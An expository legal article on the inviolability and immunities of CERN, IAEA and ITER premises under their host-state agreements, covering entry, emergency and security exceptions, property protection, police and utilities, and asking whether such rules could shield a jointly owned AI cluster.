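# Inviolability of international organization premises: what shields CERN, the IAEA and ITER from their host states, and whether it could protect a jointly owned AI cluster

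## What inviolability means and whose territory the premises are on

Inviolability is a rule of international law that bars a state's officials from entering certain premises on its own territory without the occupant's consent. It covers embassies and the premises of most international organizations, which are bodies, such as the United Nations (UN), that governments create by treaty. An organization's host state is the state on whose territory it has its premises. Treaties usually combine the rule against entry with a duty to protect the premises from intruders and a separate rule against taking the organization's property.

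Organizations need these rules because they have no territory, police or army. Every building they use stands in some state, and that state could enter it, remove the equipment, cut the electricity or refuse visas to the staff. An embassy is also exposed, but the government that sent it can retaliate against the host's own embassy. An organization hosts no embassies, so it has little to retaliate with. An AI cluster (a data center of linked AI chips for training or running large models) would be in the same position as an organization if several states paid for it and one of them hosted it.

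Three organizations with costly or sensitive facilities show how the arrangement works. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs particle accelerators near Geneva, including the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer ring that passes under both Switzerland and France. About two dozen member states, most of them European, fund CERN. Its site was entirely in Switzerland until 1965, when it expanded into France, so CERN has two host states and a separate agreement with each.

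The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has its seat in Vienna and about 180 member states. Its inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency also has laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside the city, where staff analyze samples inspectors bring back.

ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor at Cadarache in southern France. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, so France hosts a machine partly owned by governments with which it has serious disputes.

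### The rules and the reason for them

The status of such a site usually rests on two kinds of treaty. A general treaty binds every member state that joins it, wherever in its territory the organization acts. A headquarters agreement between the organization and its host state sets out the status of the premises, staff and property in more detail. The model for general treaties is the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, known as the General Convention, which the United Nations (1946) adopted on 13 February 1946. Section 3 begins, "The premises of the United Nations shall be inviolable." It then makes UN property "immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other form of interference", wherever it is and whoever holds it, and whether the interference comes from a government department, a court or a parliament.

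Later drafters have borrowed heavily from this text and from its 1947 sister convention for the UN's specialized agencies. The Union of International Associations' *International Associations Statutes Series* (1988) describes both as frequent models when a new intergovernmental body settles in a host country. A UN Secretariat study of practice (United Nations, 1967) found that the IAEA's general agreement on immunities is mostly the same as the 1947 convention or very close to it. The repetition of the same words across treaties is therefore better evidence of a drafting habit than of many governments each having thought the clause through.

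Section 3 contains two protections that are easy to confuse. Inviolability protects a place, so a host breaches it by sending officials in. A host can breach immunity from requisition, which protects property, without entering the site, for instance by freezing a bank account or passing an expropriation law. Article 6 of the agreement that the Conseil fédéral suisse (1955), the Swiss government, made with CERN bans search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation of CERN's goods wherever they are, so a crate of magnets on a lorry in Switzerland is still protected after it leaves the premises. In Vienna the equivalent clause is Section 20 of the IAEA's *Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Republic of Austria* (1957). That agreement defines property to include whatever the agency holds or administers for its statutory work, so the protection should cover equipment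 that a member state has lent to it.

Immunity from legal process, meaning protection from being sued, is a separate rule. In July 2019 a former IAEA employee sued the agency in Vienna for €10,916.43 and other relief over her grading and early retirement. The Vienna labor court dismissed the case in January 2020 because Section 19 makes the agency immune from legal process. She then asked Austria's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof (2021), to strike that section down. The federal government replied, among other things, that this would not help her, because Section 9 would still keep Austrian officials from serving or enforcing a judgment inside the seat, and Section 20 would still protect the agency's property from execution. The court rejected her application. The labor court had dismissed the suit because of who the defendant was, without treating the agency's building as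 lying outside Austria.

All these protections exist so that the organizations can do their work. Article 105 of the UN Charter gives the UN, in the territory of each member, "such privileges and immunities as are necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes". Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss, then CERN's Legal Counsel, explained in CERN Bulletin's *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities* that without immunities, a state where CERN operates could choose which staff get work permits and could tax CERN's income, which is money paid in by the other member states. One member could then control or profit from what all of them own. ITER likewise says its status is meant to rule out "any means of pressure or control from a Member or Government".

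This reasoning also limits the protections, because an organization that has immunity so that it can do its work has no claim to immunity its work does not require. Under one article of the Swiss agreement with CERN, the immunities exist only to secure the free functioning of the organization and the independence of its staff, and the Director-General must lift an official's immunity when it obstructs justice and lifting it would not harm CERN's interests. This reasoning does not require the organization to have sovereignty over its site.

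### Keeping out and keeping others out

Inviolability under the treaties imposes two different duties on the host state. The first is to keep its own officials out. Under Section 9 of the IAEA agreement, Austrian officers and anyone else exercising public authority in Austria may enter the seat on official duty only with the Director General's consent and on conditions the Director General approves. Serving court papers or seizing private property there requires express consent. The host complies by staying out, and a breach is easy to recognize. Treaties differ on entry during fires and similar emergencies.

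The duty to protect requires the host state to act against people who are not officials. Section 10 obliges the Austrian authorities to "exercise due diligence" to prevent anyone from disturbing the seat by trying to break in or causing trouble just outside it, and to post as many police on the boundary as this takes. Due diligence is a standard of effort. Austria has probably met it if a mob gets in despite a serious police cordon, but has breached it if the police stood by. Cases in between leave much room for argument about what the authorities knew and how many officers they could spare. The police stay on the boundary unless the Director General asks for officers inside to keep order.

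The wording of this second duty varies more than that of the first. The 1947 headquarters agreement between the United Nations and the United States covers unauthorized entry by "groups of persons", while the 1957 Austrian agreement covers "any person or group of persons", which clearly includes a lone intruder. The 1955 Swiss agreement with CERN has no police protection clause. Article 3 only forbids Swiss officials to enter without the express consent of the Director-General or an authorized representative. CERN can still call the Swiss police, but the agreement doesn't specify how much protection they owe it.

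Under the UN and IAEA agreements, the national government is ultimately responsible for both duties, even where city or provincial police have to act.

### Why the premises remain host territory

People often mistakenly conclude that a building police may not enter is outside the country. *The International Territory in the Middle of New York City*, an article in the popular magazine *Mental Floss*, describes the UN headquarters as international territory, "exempt from any local law". The idea comes from an old legal doctrine, extraterritoriality, which treated an embassy as though it stood on the soil of the state that sent it.

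The IAEA agreement is the best case for extraterritoriality, because it uses the word. Article III is titled "Extraterritoriality of the headquarters seat", and in Section 7(a) the Austrian government "recognizes the extraterritoriality of the headquarters seat" and places the seat under the IAEA's control and authority "as provided in this Agreement". But the next two paragraphs give the word a much narrower meaning than a reader might expect. Under Section 7(b), Austrian law applies inside the seat except where the agreement or an IAEA regulation departs from it. Under Section 7(c), Austrian courts and other authorities have jurisdiction over acts and transactions there unless the agreement provides otherwise.

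The most important exception is in Section 8, which lets the IAEA make regulations for the seat to establish the conditions it needs to carry out its functions. If it issued a rule on laboratory shifts that contradicted an Austrian statute on working hours, the statute would cease to apply inside the seat to the extent of the conflict. Austria could object that the rule was beyond the IAEA's powers, or that there was no real conflict. If talks failed, the dispute would go to three arbitrators. The foreign minister names one, the Director General another, and those two choose the chair. If they cannot agree on a chair within six months, the President of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, picks one at the request of either side.

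While a dispute is pending, the IAEA's rule applies, and the Austrian law does not, "to the extent that the IAEA claims it to be inconsistent". The agency's claim alone is therefore enough to suspend a national statute on its premises, possibly for a long time, since appointing the full tribunal could take half a year. This matters a great deal to an organization that cannot use force, because the host has to sue, or at least complain, while the organization carries on. The clause would be a real obstacle to a state that wanted to use regulation to control an international facility.

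The IAEA's power under Section 8 to displace Austrian law with its own regulations is still limited. The regulations must serve the agency's functions, the arbitrators' decision is final, and reasonable Austrian fire and sanitary rules apply regardless. Section 8 makes sense only if the seat is in Austria, because otherwise there would be no Austrian law there to displace. The rest of the agreement fits this reading. Under Section 3 Austria grants the IAEA "permanent use and occupation" of the seat, which is what an owner grants an occupier and far less than a transfer of territory. Under Section 52, as the Verfassungsgerichtshof reprints it, the purpose of the whole agreement is to let the agency do its work at its headquarters in the Republic of Austria.

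It is hard to see what the word "extraterritoriality" does by itself, because the United Nations agreement of 1947 doesn't use it and still gives the UN's New York headquarters almost the same legal position as the IAEA's. The headquarters district is under the UN's control and authority, but federal, state and local law applies there by default and American courts have jurisdiction. UN regulations displace conflicting American law and prevail until arbitrators settle a dispute. One small difference is that the carve-out in the UN agreement covers only fire protection and omits sanitary rules. A lawyer for the IAEA could still argue that the parties included the word for a reason and that a doubtful clause should therefore be read generously, but the comparison with New York weakens that argument. *Mental Floss* also quotes the UN on conflicting federal, state or local law, the subject of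 Section 8, but that section removes American law only where it conflicts with a valid UN regulation.

The 1955 Swiss agreement with CERN does not use the word either. It declares the land and buildings inviolable but, unlike the Austrian text, does not state which law applies inside or let the organization make regulations that override national law. Two other articles suggest that this silence does not put the site outside Swiss law. Article 23 commits CERN to cooperate with the Swiss authorities so that people observe police regulations, which presupposes that Swiss police regulations apply. Article 25 frees Switzerland from international responsibility for what CERN does "sur son territoire", on Swiss territory. The French part of the site comes under a separate agreement with France.

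Of the three organizations, ITER is the most subject to host-state law. Its buildings are inviolable, so French officials need consent to enter, and its property is immune from requisition. But French nuclear law applies on the site, and Article 14 of ITER's founding treaty requires the organization to cooperate with the authorities to ensure that people there observe French rules on health and safety, nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and the environment.

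The UN's buildings in New York and Geneva are inviolable, although the UN owns the land only in New York. In August 1947 it agreed to buy part of that site from the city for $1,494,000, payable in five annual installments. The contract, reprinted in a study by the United Nations Secretariat, made the land subject to the zoning laws of "any governmental authority" and let the city take it back if the UN stopped using it as its headquarters. The headquarters agreement also bars the UN from selling the land without American consent. In Geneva the UN owns the buildings it took over from its predecessor, the League of Nations, and has the exclusive right to use the ground they stand on, but the town owns the land. An organization that buys its land outright is better protected against a landlord, but it holds its title under the host's property law, like any other buyer.

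### A theft inside the seat

A New York criminal case shows what happens when someone commits an ordinary crime on inviolable premises. A grand jury indicted Coumatos, an American inventory clerk at UN headquarters, on 44 counts of grand larceny for thefts by fraud he had allegedly committed there. City police arrested him in the Bronx. He argued that the court had no jurisdiction because he was a UN employee and the United States had ceded the premises to the UN in 1947. He also argued that the UN had to consent before a grand jury could indict him, and that its consent had come too late.

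In *People v. Coumatos*, Mulcahy (1962) rejected each point for reasons that follow the text of the agreement. As an employee, Coumatos had functional immunity, which covers only acts done in an official capacity, and he did not claim that the thefts had anything to do with his job. Being inside the headquarters district did not exempt him either, because Section 7 applies local law there and gives local courts jurisdiction over what happens there. The UN could not have tried him itself, since it had no criminal court and Section 10 lets it expel or exclude people but leaves arrest and punishment to the American authorities. The judge observed that if New York's courts had no jurisdiction over the headquarters, dishonest employees would escape trial altogether. He read the promise of inviolability narrowly, as barring officers only from entering to perform official duties without the Secretary-General's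 agreement. The police had never gone in, so they had not needed consent to arrest Coumatos, and the grand jury had not needed it to indict him. The judge found him guilty on the 40 counts that the prosecution had not withdrawn.

*People v. Coumatos* (1967) is one trial court's ruling on easy facts, since the UN cooperated and nobody forced entry. It therefore does not settle what a court should do with a suspect whom police seized inside the premises without permission. The published summary of the case can also mislead. It describes the arrest as having taken place "outside United Nations territory", although the decision depended on there being no such territory in the sense the defendant needed.

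Police would investigate the same theft at the IAEA in much the same way under the IAEA agreement. Austrian detectives could question willing witnesses in town, search the suspect's flat and arrest him on the street without asking the agency. To examine the storeroom they would need the Director General's consent, which could come with conditions, such as an escort or a list of rooms. They would also need express consent to open the suspect's locker and seize his belongings. The inventory records would be harder to get, because the agency's archives are inviolable wherever they are. The police could not force the IAEA to hand over even a copy that an employee had left in a car. The agency could not hide the man, because Section 9(b) obliges it to prevent the seat from becoming a refuge for people avoiding arrest. It could not try him either. Austrian prosecutors would bring the case in an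 Austrian court under Austrian criminal law, and his immunity as an official would not protect him, because Section 38 limits it to acts in his official capacity.

Austria therefore needs the Director General's consent to enter the premises, and so to collect much of the evidence, but it does not need that consent to prosecute. An uncooperative agency could make a conviction very difficult, but the theft would still have taken place in Austria.

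## When the treaties let the host enter or take property

The IAEA can keep Austrian detectives out of a storeroom because its agreement with Austria requires consent to entry in every case. Other treaties give the host more freedom to act. An assumed-consent clause treats consent as given in a fire or similar emergency. A security clause reserves or regulates the host's right to take measures for its own security. A government that wanted to enter an international facility and stay there would probably use one of these clauses as its legal excuse.

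The main promises to the three organizations are in six texts, three of which cover CERN. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne* (1955) applies to the Swiss part of CERN's site. France signed its own agreement with CERN in 1965 and revised it in 1972, and Senator Taittinger's *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (1972) summarizes the revised articles for the French Senate. The third CERN text is a 2004 protocol open to all of its member states, published in the UK Government's *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2007). The IAEA has a 1957 agreement with Austria. ITER has the *Agreement on the privileges and immunities* (2006), but France is not a party to it in its own name, so it signed a headquarters agreement with ITER in 2007. That agreement appears in the Journal officiel de la République française's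 *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (2008).

| Text | Who may consent to entry | Emergencies | Taking of property | The host's security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 agreement of the Swiss Federal Council with CERN | Director-General or authorized representative, expressly | No clause | Bans search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other seizure or interference | Nothing affects Switzerland's right to take all useful precautions; the two sides agree on measures to protect CERN |
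| 1972 French agreement with CERN, as summarized by Taittinger | Articles III and IV deal with this; the summary gives no detail | No mention in the summary | No mention in the summary | Nothing affects France's right to take useful measures |
| 2004 CERN Protocol, as printed by the UK Government | Director-General or authorized representative, expressly | Host may assume consent in a "fire or other disaster" if asking is impracticable | Bans requisition, confiscation, expropriation, sequestration and other seizure or interference; minor exceptions | Nothing prejudices a state's right to take precautionary measures; it must approach CERN unless that is impracticable |
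| 1957 agreement of the IAEA with Austria | Director General or designated officer, who also sets conditions | No clause, but reasonable fire and sanitary rules apply | Bans search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other interference; Austria must prevent dispossession | Precautions must not prejudice the agency's independent and proper working |
| 2006 privileges agreement of ITER | Not specified | No clause | Bans requisition, confiscation, expropriation and sequestration; minor exceptions | No clause |
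| 2007 French agreement with ITER, from the Journal officiel de la République française | Director-General or delegate, in advance | Presumes consent in a fire or similar event, and after French authorities find an "anomaly" | Same as 2006 | No general clause, but French law on nuclear safety, licensing and malicious acts applies |

The table lists what governments promised, which is not evidence of how they behave. The wording still matters because an organization has little else to base its case on.

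### The ground that inviolability covers

The 1955 agreement protects CERN's "terrains et locaux", its land and premises, without any limit. CERN then outgrew its first site, and in 1971 its member states agreed to build a much larger accelerator in a tunnel about 40 meters down. Taittinger put the land for it at roughly 480 hectares, of which France was to supply 411. Neither host wanted its police shut out of all the countryside above the ring. The French agreement of 1972 therefore limited inviolability to premises, enclosed land and underground installations.

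Switzerland followed a year later without renegotiating its treaty. In the Swiss Federal Council's *Échange de lettres des 13 juillet/21 août 1973* (1973), the government proposed reading Article 3 of the 1955 agreement in the same way. CERN accepted within six weeks, and the letters became part of the agreement. French or Swiss officers can now cross an open field above the tunnel without consent, but they need it to go through a gate or down a shaft.

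Nothing suggests that the hosts were trying to weaken CERN. They were giving it more land, and according to Taittinger the 1972 revision also gave CERN a legal status throughout France, as it had requested, whereas its earlier status had covered only the land it leased. But the exchange shows that a single sentence in a letter can change the protected area.

The IAEA's seat is whatever area the agency and Austria define in supplemental agreements, whether or not it is fenced, plus any building the agency uses for meetings with the government's approval. That is clearer than CERN's rule, though it gives Austria a say over each new parcel. ITER's texts are the least clear. The 2006 agreement protects "buildings and premises" and the French version of the 2007 agreement protects "bâtiments" and "locaux", with no mention of land. France could argue that the roads and yards between the buildings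 are unprotected, citing the CERN Protocol, which lists "grounds" separately. ITER would answer that "premises" ordinarily includes the land that goes with a building.

### Fires, disasters and anomalies

Under Article 3(3) of the CERN Protocol, a host may treat the Director-General's authorization as granted if a "fire or other disaster" requires prompt protective action and it is not practicable to ask for express consent. The language closely follows the rule for consulates in the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which lacks the practicability condition. The treaty on embassies has no emergency exception.

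A host state that wanted to see what was on CERN's computers could use a cyberattack on the data center as a pretext for entry only while CERN's management was out of reach. The Protocol does not define "disaster". Since the word follows "fire", a tribunal would probably expect something similar, such as a flood, an explosion or a release of radiation, but a determined government could argue otherwise. It would have more trouble meeting the other conditions. Entry must be for protective action, and copying disks protects nobody from a cyberattack. The host can also assume the Director-General's consent only when it is unable to ask for it, so it must ask if it can reach him or her by telephone, and must accept a refusal. A host that had cut the phone lines itself could hardly claim that it was unable to ask.

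The clause gives CERN less protection on timing. The host decides at the time whether there is a disaster, and CERN can only complain afterward. Article 3(3) also doesn't set a time by which the officials have to leave. CERN's best argument is that assumed consent ends as soon as someone can ask for actual consent.

Assumed consent is also limited to entry. The Protocol still protects archives and property during a fire, so firefighters may break down a door, but police who follow them in may not take the servers.

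France had used a similar clause much earlier, in its 1976 agreement with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which was submitted to the French Sénat. The agreement presumed the Director-General's consent to "necessary" entry in a fire or other "catastrophe" that called for rapid protective action. The CERN Protocol lacks the useful requirement that entry be necessary.

#### Why the clause may not apply in Geneva

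Under Article 22 of the Protocol, CERN's agreements with its host states prevail if they conflict with the Protocol, and the Protocol does not "limit or prejudice" them. The 1955 Swiss agreement requires express consent for entry and has no exception for fires. If Switzerland relied on the Protocol to enter without asking, CERN could answer that the older, stricter rule governs.

Switzerland could reply that there is no conflict, because the 1955 text does not mention fires and the Protocol only fills that gap. That reading seems weaker, because Article 3 of the 1955 agreement already covers every entry by a Swiss official, and consent that the host assumes is not express.

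The Protocol's emergency clause, Article 3(3), therefore matters most in member states where CERN has no site agreement. According to the preamble, the reason for the Protocol was the spread of CERN's work, staff and equipment into all the participating countries. In Britain, where the Protocol took effect on 22 February 2007, the clause would apply in full to a CERN office or workshop.

The two hosts have dealt with emergencies at the main site differently, by agreeing on procedures that let rescue services in without giving the police a general ground for entry. An annex to the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse* (1965), the treaty between Switzerland and France about the site, lets either country's rescue services work on the other's side of the border inside CERN. The current version, in force since 2019, allows this at the Director-General's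 request, or on the services' own initiative within the commitments that the two states have made to CERN.

#### The IAEA's missing clause

Section 8(c) of the IAEA agreement preserves the "reasonable application of fire protection or sanitary regulations", but it gives officials no right to enter the seat. It qualifies only Section 8 ("This section shall not prevent"), which covers whose rules apply inside the seat, while Section 9 covers entry. An Austrian fire inspector can insist that the agency follow the fire code and still need permission to go in and check. Section 12(c) treats utilities in much the same way. The Director General must, on request, make suitable arrangements for workers to inspect and repair pipes and cables in the seat, so the agency owes them access but decides how they get it.

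The agreement defines "Director General" to include any officer he designates, so a duty officer can have the authority to let in the fire brigade at night. If the crew could find nobody and broke down the gate, Austria would have breached the letter of Section 9. It would have to rely on general international law, where a plea of necessity requires a grave and imminent peril and no other way of meeting it. The agency would be very unlikely to complain. Leaving out an emergency clause has the advantage that a government acting in bad faith cannot cite one to justify entry.

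A later, undated Austrian draft agreement with Interpol, the international police organization, which the Austrian Parliament published, repeats the IAEA agreement's sentence on official entry almost word for word, but adds that consent "shall be deemed to have been given" in a "fire or other such emergency" that requires immediate protective measures. Austrian officials apparently did not think the old sentence already implied this, although they may only have wanted to spell it out. The change does not weaken the IAEA's position. Section 49(c) obliges Austria to offer the agency any better terms it grants to another intergovernmental organization, and nothing obliges the agency to accept worse ones.

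#### France's wider right to enter ITER

The 2006 ITER agreement has the least detailed inviolability clause of the six. Article 2 simply declares the buildings and premises inviolable. But Article 22 requires ITER to cooperate with the host on safety and licensing and allows the headquarters agreement to set the procedure, a provision France used.

Article 3 of the 2007 agreement still requires the Director-General's prior consent as a general rule. It then presumes that consent in a fire or an event of the same kind ("de même nature") that could threaten public safety or that requires immediate measures. Unlike in the CERN Protocol, the presumption does not depend on whether the French authorities could have telephoned first. The article also treats the Director-General as having consented to inspections, some of them unannounced, in a periodic program that the two sides agree on. For nuclear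 safety, the agreement initially set the number of inspections at five to ten a year.

The widest exception applies when French authorities record an anomaly at ITER. Consent to inspections is then presumed, and these inspections fall outside the yearly limit. The presumption lasts until the authorities and the Director-General agree that ITER has fully carried out all the corrective measures. France alone therefore decides when this right of entry begins, and can extend it by refusing to agree that the work is finished. None of the other five texts gives a host an exception this broad.

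The inspections are limited to the fields in which ITER has to follow French rules, so an "anomaly" in its accounts or politics would not count. Officials also have to put their findings to the Director-General in writing. But a regulator acting on the government's instructions could probably find something out of order on a nuclear construction site in any month.

France can also order ITER to stop operating. Under Article 12 of the agreement's annex, if the two sides disagree about whether ITER is complying, France notifies it of the corrections it wants. If they reach no solution within the time allowed, French authorities may take or impose any protective measure, and in an emergency may order ITER to suspend operation. If the risk is serious and imminent, they can do so immediately. This power makes sense for a reactor that will hold radioactive fuel, but a hostile government could misuse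 it to close the project without seizing any property.

### The host's own security

Under Article 26 of the Swiss agreement with CERN, nothing in the agreement affects the Swiss government's right to take "toutes les précautions utiles" (all useful precautions) in the interest of the country's security. Taittinger reports a similar rule in Article XXII of the French agreement. Under Article 15 of the Protocol, nothing in the Protocol affects a state's right to take "precautionary measures in the interest of its security". Read literally, all three articles override every other provision, including inviolability and the ban on requisition.

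The Swiss text and the Protocol require the host to contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow and to reach "mutual agreement" on "the measures necessary to protect the interests of the Organization". This does not give CERN a veto, because the host chooses its own precautions. If Swiss police believed that someone had hidden a bomb at CERN, the government could decide to clear and search the site, and its talks with CERN would be about how to keep the magnets cold in the meantime. The Protocol is slightly looser than the 1955 agreement, since it also covers public order and excuses the host from approaching CERN where that is not practicable. If the two conflicted in Geneva, the 1955 agreement would again prevail under Article 22.

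Section 47 of the IAEA agreement also requires Austria to approach the agency, and its phrase about mutual agreement likewise refers to protecting the agency's interests. It doesn't clearly give the IAEA a veto either. It is better for the agency in that it contains no general reservation. Austria's precautions have to be "without prejudice to the independent and proper working of the IAEA", which gives arbitrators a standard to apply. Under that standard, Austria could search a building for a bomb, at least if it returned the building promptly, but it could not take over the laboratories and run them itself, however sincere its fears. The section's reference to precautions "affecting the operation of any Article" does help Austria, because it shows that the drafters evidently expected that a security measure might affect the rule on entry.

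#### How far the word "security" stretches

None of the agreements defines security. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010) is the best evidence of how the parties to the CERN clauses understand the term. In it, the two host states and CERN set common rules on radiation and the safety of CERN's accelerators. The preamble relies on Article 26 and Article XXII, so all three parties accepted that a clause about the security of the state could support rules about radiation doses and waste. That is a broad reading, even if the French word "sécurité", which covers safety as well as protection from enemies, partly explains it.

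Under Article 10 of the same agreement, the measures may include a request ("une demande") that CERN suspend operation. Three years earlier, France had reserved the power to order a suspension at ITER. CERN can cite the difference as a sign that neither host believed it could simply switch the accelerators off. But "may include" leaves room for stronger measures. Also, according to CERN, the host states sent their nuclear safety and public health authorities to negotiate, and an interior ministry might read Article 26 differently.

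Switzerland could argue that the clause lets it seize the accelerators, because "nothing in this agreement" includes the ban on requisition. There are good replies to this. A precaution guards against a harm, so taking a machine because it is valuable does not qualify. The duty to agree on protecting CERN's interests would make no sense if the host could eliminate those interests. The agreement also exists to secure CERN's free functioning. The case is harder if a government sincerely believes, or convincingly pretends to believe, that the equipment itself is dangerous in foreign hands. Temporary control of the site would then look like a precaution, and the dispute would be over how long control could last and still count as temporary.

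The 1965 convention between Switzerland and France settles which country acts on which side of the border, and gives neither of them new powers over CERN. Article V has each state take all the measures it judges necessary for its security, and consultation with CERN is optional. But CERN is not a party to the convention, and Article III requires both states' authorities to respect CERN's rights under its own agreements.

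ITER's texts have no general security clause. France would have to rely on the rules ITER has promised to obey, including those on licensing and protection against malicious acts. A government that wanted to interfere would find the power to suspend operation more useful than most security clauses.

### Taking property

All the texts in the table except Taittinger's summary expressly rule out requisition and expropriation. The ban applies even if the host offers compensation, whereas ordinary property law usually lets a government take land for a public purpose if it pays. The IAEA agreement, the CERN Protocol and the General Convention also rule out taking by legislation.

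The two agreements from the 1950s have the fullest wording, banning searches as well as seizures and ending with a general ban on interference. The Protocol omits searches but keeps the general ban. ITER's texts omit both. They give immunity from requisition, confiscation, expropriation and sequestration (the holding of property pending a decision), and from administrative and provisional judicial constraint. If French officials opened a crate of ITER components on a lorry, ITER would have to argue that a search is a form of administrative constraint. If Swiss officials opened a CERN crate in transit, CERN could cite its agreement's explicit ban on searches.

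The exceptions are narrow. The Protocol allows temporary measures after accidents with CERN's vehicles, and the attachment of a staff member's salary to pay a debt. ITER's property is open to claims over vehicle accidents and to enforcement of arbitration awards, so a contractor who had won an award could in principle seek to seize its assets. None of these exceptions lets a government take equipment for its own use.

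The ITER agreements protect "the ITER Organization's property and assets". The members' own agencies also supply goods to the project, and the agreements may not protect a component that still belongs to one of those agencies. The IAEA's definition avoids this problem because it also covers borrowed equipment.

Section 2(c) of the IAEA agreement covers the land under the agency's buildings. It requires Austrian authorities to take "whatever action may be necessary" to ensure that nobody dispossesses the agency of any part of its seat without its express consent. This goes further than a promise not to expropriate, because the federal government would also have to step in if a court awarded the land to a private claimant or the city wanted a strip of it for a road. CERN's Swiss agreement has no equivalent, and a ban on taking the organization's property does not obviously protect its use of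 land that belongs to someone else. In France, CERN began with 40 hectares on what Taittinger calls a symbolic lease.

The ITER agreement also requires the organization to hand its installations over to France, with a fund to pay for dismantling them, once it has finished its experiments and put the reactor into a safe final state. By then the plant will be a radioactive liability. France takes over the cost and risk of clearing it away and must report to the members that paid into the fund.

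### Ending the promise lawfully

A host can also try to end its obligations. Under Article 30 of the 1955 headquarters agreement, Switzerland or CERN may ask for a revision, and if the talks fail, either may withdraw on two years' notice. Switzerland could therefore leave the agreement without breaching it. The Protocol would then become much more important to CERN, because it would still bind any host state that had joined it.

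Austria has no such way out of its agreement with the IAEA, which ends only by mutual consent or if the agency moves its headquarters out of the country. Under Section 2(a), only the agency can decide to move. The draft agreement with Interpol, by contrast, would have let either side leave on six months' notice. France's agreement with ITER lasts as long as ITER's founding treaty, which according to the French Sénat runs for 35 years and can be renewed for ten more.

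### A British agreement from 2024

Article 5 of the UK Government's *Host Country Agreement* (2024) with the European Forest Institute, an intergovernmental research body that was opening a British office, lets officials presume permission to enter in a fire or "other emergencies requiring prompt protective action". "Emergencies" is a wider word than "disaster", and the agreement does not require that asking first be impracticable. But anyone who enters this way must leave immediately if the head of the office says so. The CERN Protocol leaves open when officials who enter on presumed permission must leave, and it would be better with a similar rule.

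The ban on taking property adds freezing to the usual list of prohibited acts, which is useful now that a government is more likely to block a bank account than to remove property physically.

Article 13 gives much of this back, because nothing in the agreement affects Britain's right to take "measures it considers useful to safeguard national security or maintain law and order". The test is what the government considers useful, so arbitrators could ask little more than whether it acted in good faith. Britain doesn't have to consult the Institute about such measures. A separate paragraph requires consultation only when the government thinks the Institute's own interests need protecting. A lawyer for the Institute would start with the preamble, which rules out reading the agreement to allow interference with the Institute's self-government or the assets it needs.

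The agreement was not in force when the government published it in March 2024, and it is only one example. Neither side had much reason to fight over a security clause for a forestry office. States investing billions in a machine on British soil would have strong reason to remove "it considers" and ask for something closer to the IAEA's Section 47.

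## Police, electricity and safety inspection at CERN, the IAEA and ITER

In most years, host-state services matter more to CERN, the IAEA and ITER than the exceptions in these treaties. The organizations need police, electricity, waste disposal and, because their work involves radiation, the cooperation of safety inspectors. Austria, Switzerland and France have been willing hosts, and their arrangements show how an inviolable site works when nobody is trying to take it over.

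### Police and a border through the site

Austrian police normally stay outside the IAEA's seat. Section 10 of the agency's agreement with Austria, printed in full in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959), requires Austria to send enough officers to keep order if the Director General asks for them. The agency can still keep them out of the laboratories or the archives. Section 27 also requires Austria to protect governors, delegates and staff on their way to and from the seat.

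CERN is harder to police because the border between Switzerland and France runs through its site. Under the two countries' treaty, the *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), each country's law applies on its own part of the site, and its authorities may normally act only there.

An annex makes an exception for urgent cases. If someone steals a laptop in a Swiss workshop and walks across the site into France, Swiss police may follow, arrest the suspect on the French part and seize the laptop. They must inform the French authorities at once and hand them the suspect and the laptop. The arrest can last 48 hours while Switzerland requests a formal arrest pending extradition. Swiss law governs what the Swiss officers do in France, and they may use their weapons only in self-defense. If the suspect is French, France prosecutes the theft, although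 it took place in Switzerland.

CERN's own agreements with the two states still apply. In letters exchanged with Switzerland on the day of the convention, CERN promised not to shelter anyone wanted under a court order or caught in the act. A Director-General who calls the French police must also tell the Swiss, who may send observers if the operation reaches their side. CERN had to fence the Swiss part of its site, except where it adjoins the French part, and leave a two-meter patrol path outside the fence for Swiss customs officers.

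### Contractors and their strikes

CERN hires private firms to guard the site, maintain equipment, clean and provide transport, and these firms do not share its immunities. According to the Conseil fédéral suisse's *Message portant approbation des accords conclus avec la France et le CERN* (2012), which asked the Swiss parliament to approve two new agreements, ordinary law applied to them on each side of the border. An electrician who worked on both sides in one day was therefore entitled to Swiss pay and hours for part of the day and French pay and hours for the rest. The rule was very hard to apply or check, and some firms did not strictly follow it. Their employees' strikes and demonstrations regularly paralyzed CERN's work for many years.

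CERN could not solve the problem by itself because the laws were its hosts', so its Director-General raised it with them in January 2003. The unions wanted a single labor code for the whole site, but French and Swiss rules on pay and hours were too far apart. Applying the law of the country where a firm had its offices would have let firms move to whichever side was cheaper. The negotiators chose the law of the country where the larger part of the work under a contract is likely to take place. CERN determines which country that is for each contract and tells firms when it invites bids.

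France also needed permission from the European Commission, which first concluded that the subject fell within the European Union's powers. The parties signed in October 2010, and the new rules took effect in January 2014, eleven years after CERN asked. Labor inspectors from both countries may now visit the entire site to check on contractors.

This dispute stopped work at CERN even though nobody involved wanted to harm the organization. A hostile host could stop work deliberately, for instance by barring firms from taking contracts at the site or denying work permits to their foreign employees. CERN could complain that this violated its right to function freely, but the contractors would have no immunity of their own.

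### Electricity

Section 12 of the IAEA agreement requires the Austrian authorities, at the Director General's request, to use their powers to ensure that the seat has electricity, water, gas, telephone lines and other public services, including snow removal from the streets. If a service fails or is about to fail, they must give the agency's needs the same importance as those of "essential agencies of the Government" and act so that its work does not suffer. Where the authorities supply the electricity or control its price, the agency pays no more than the lowest comparable rate for Austrian government departments.

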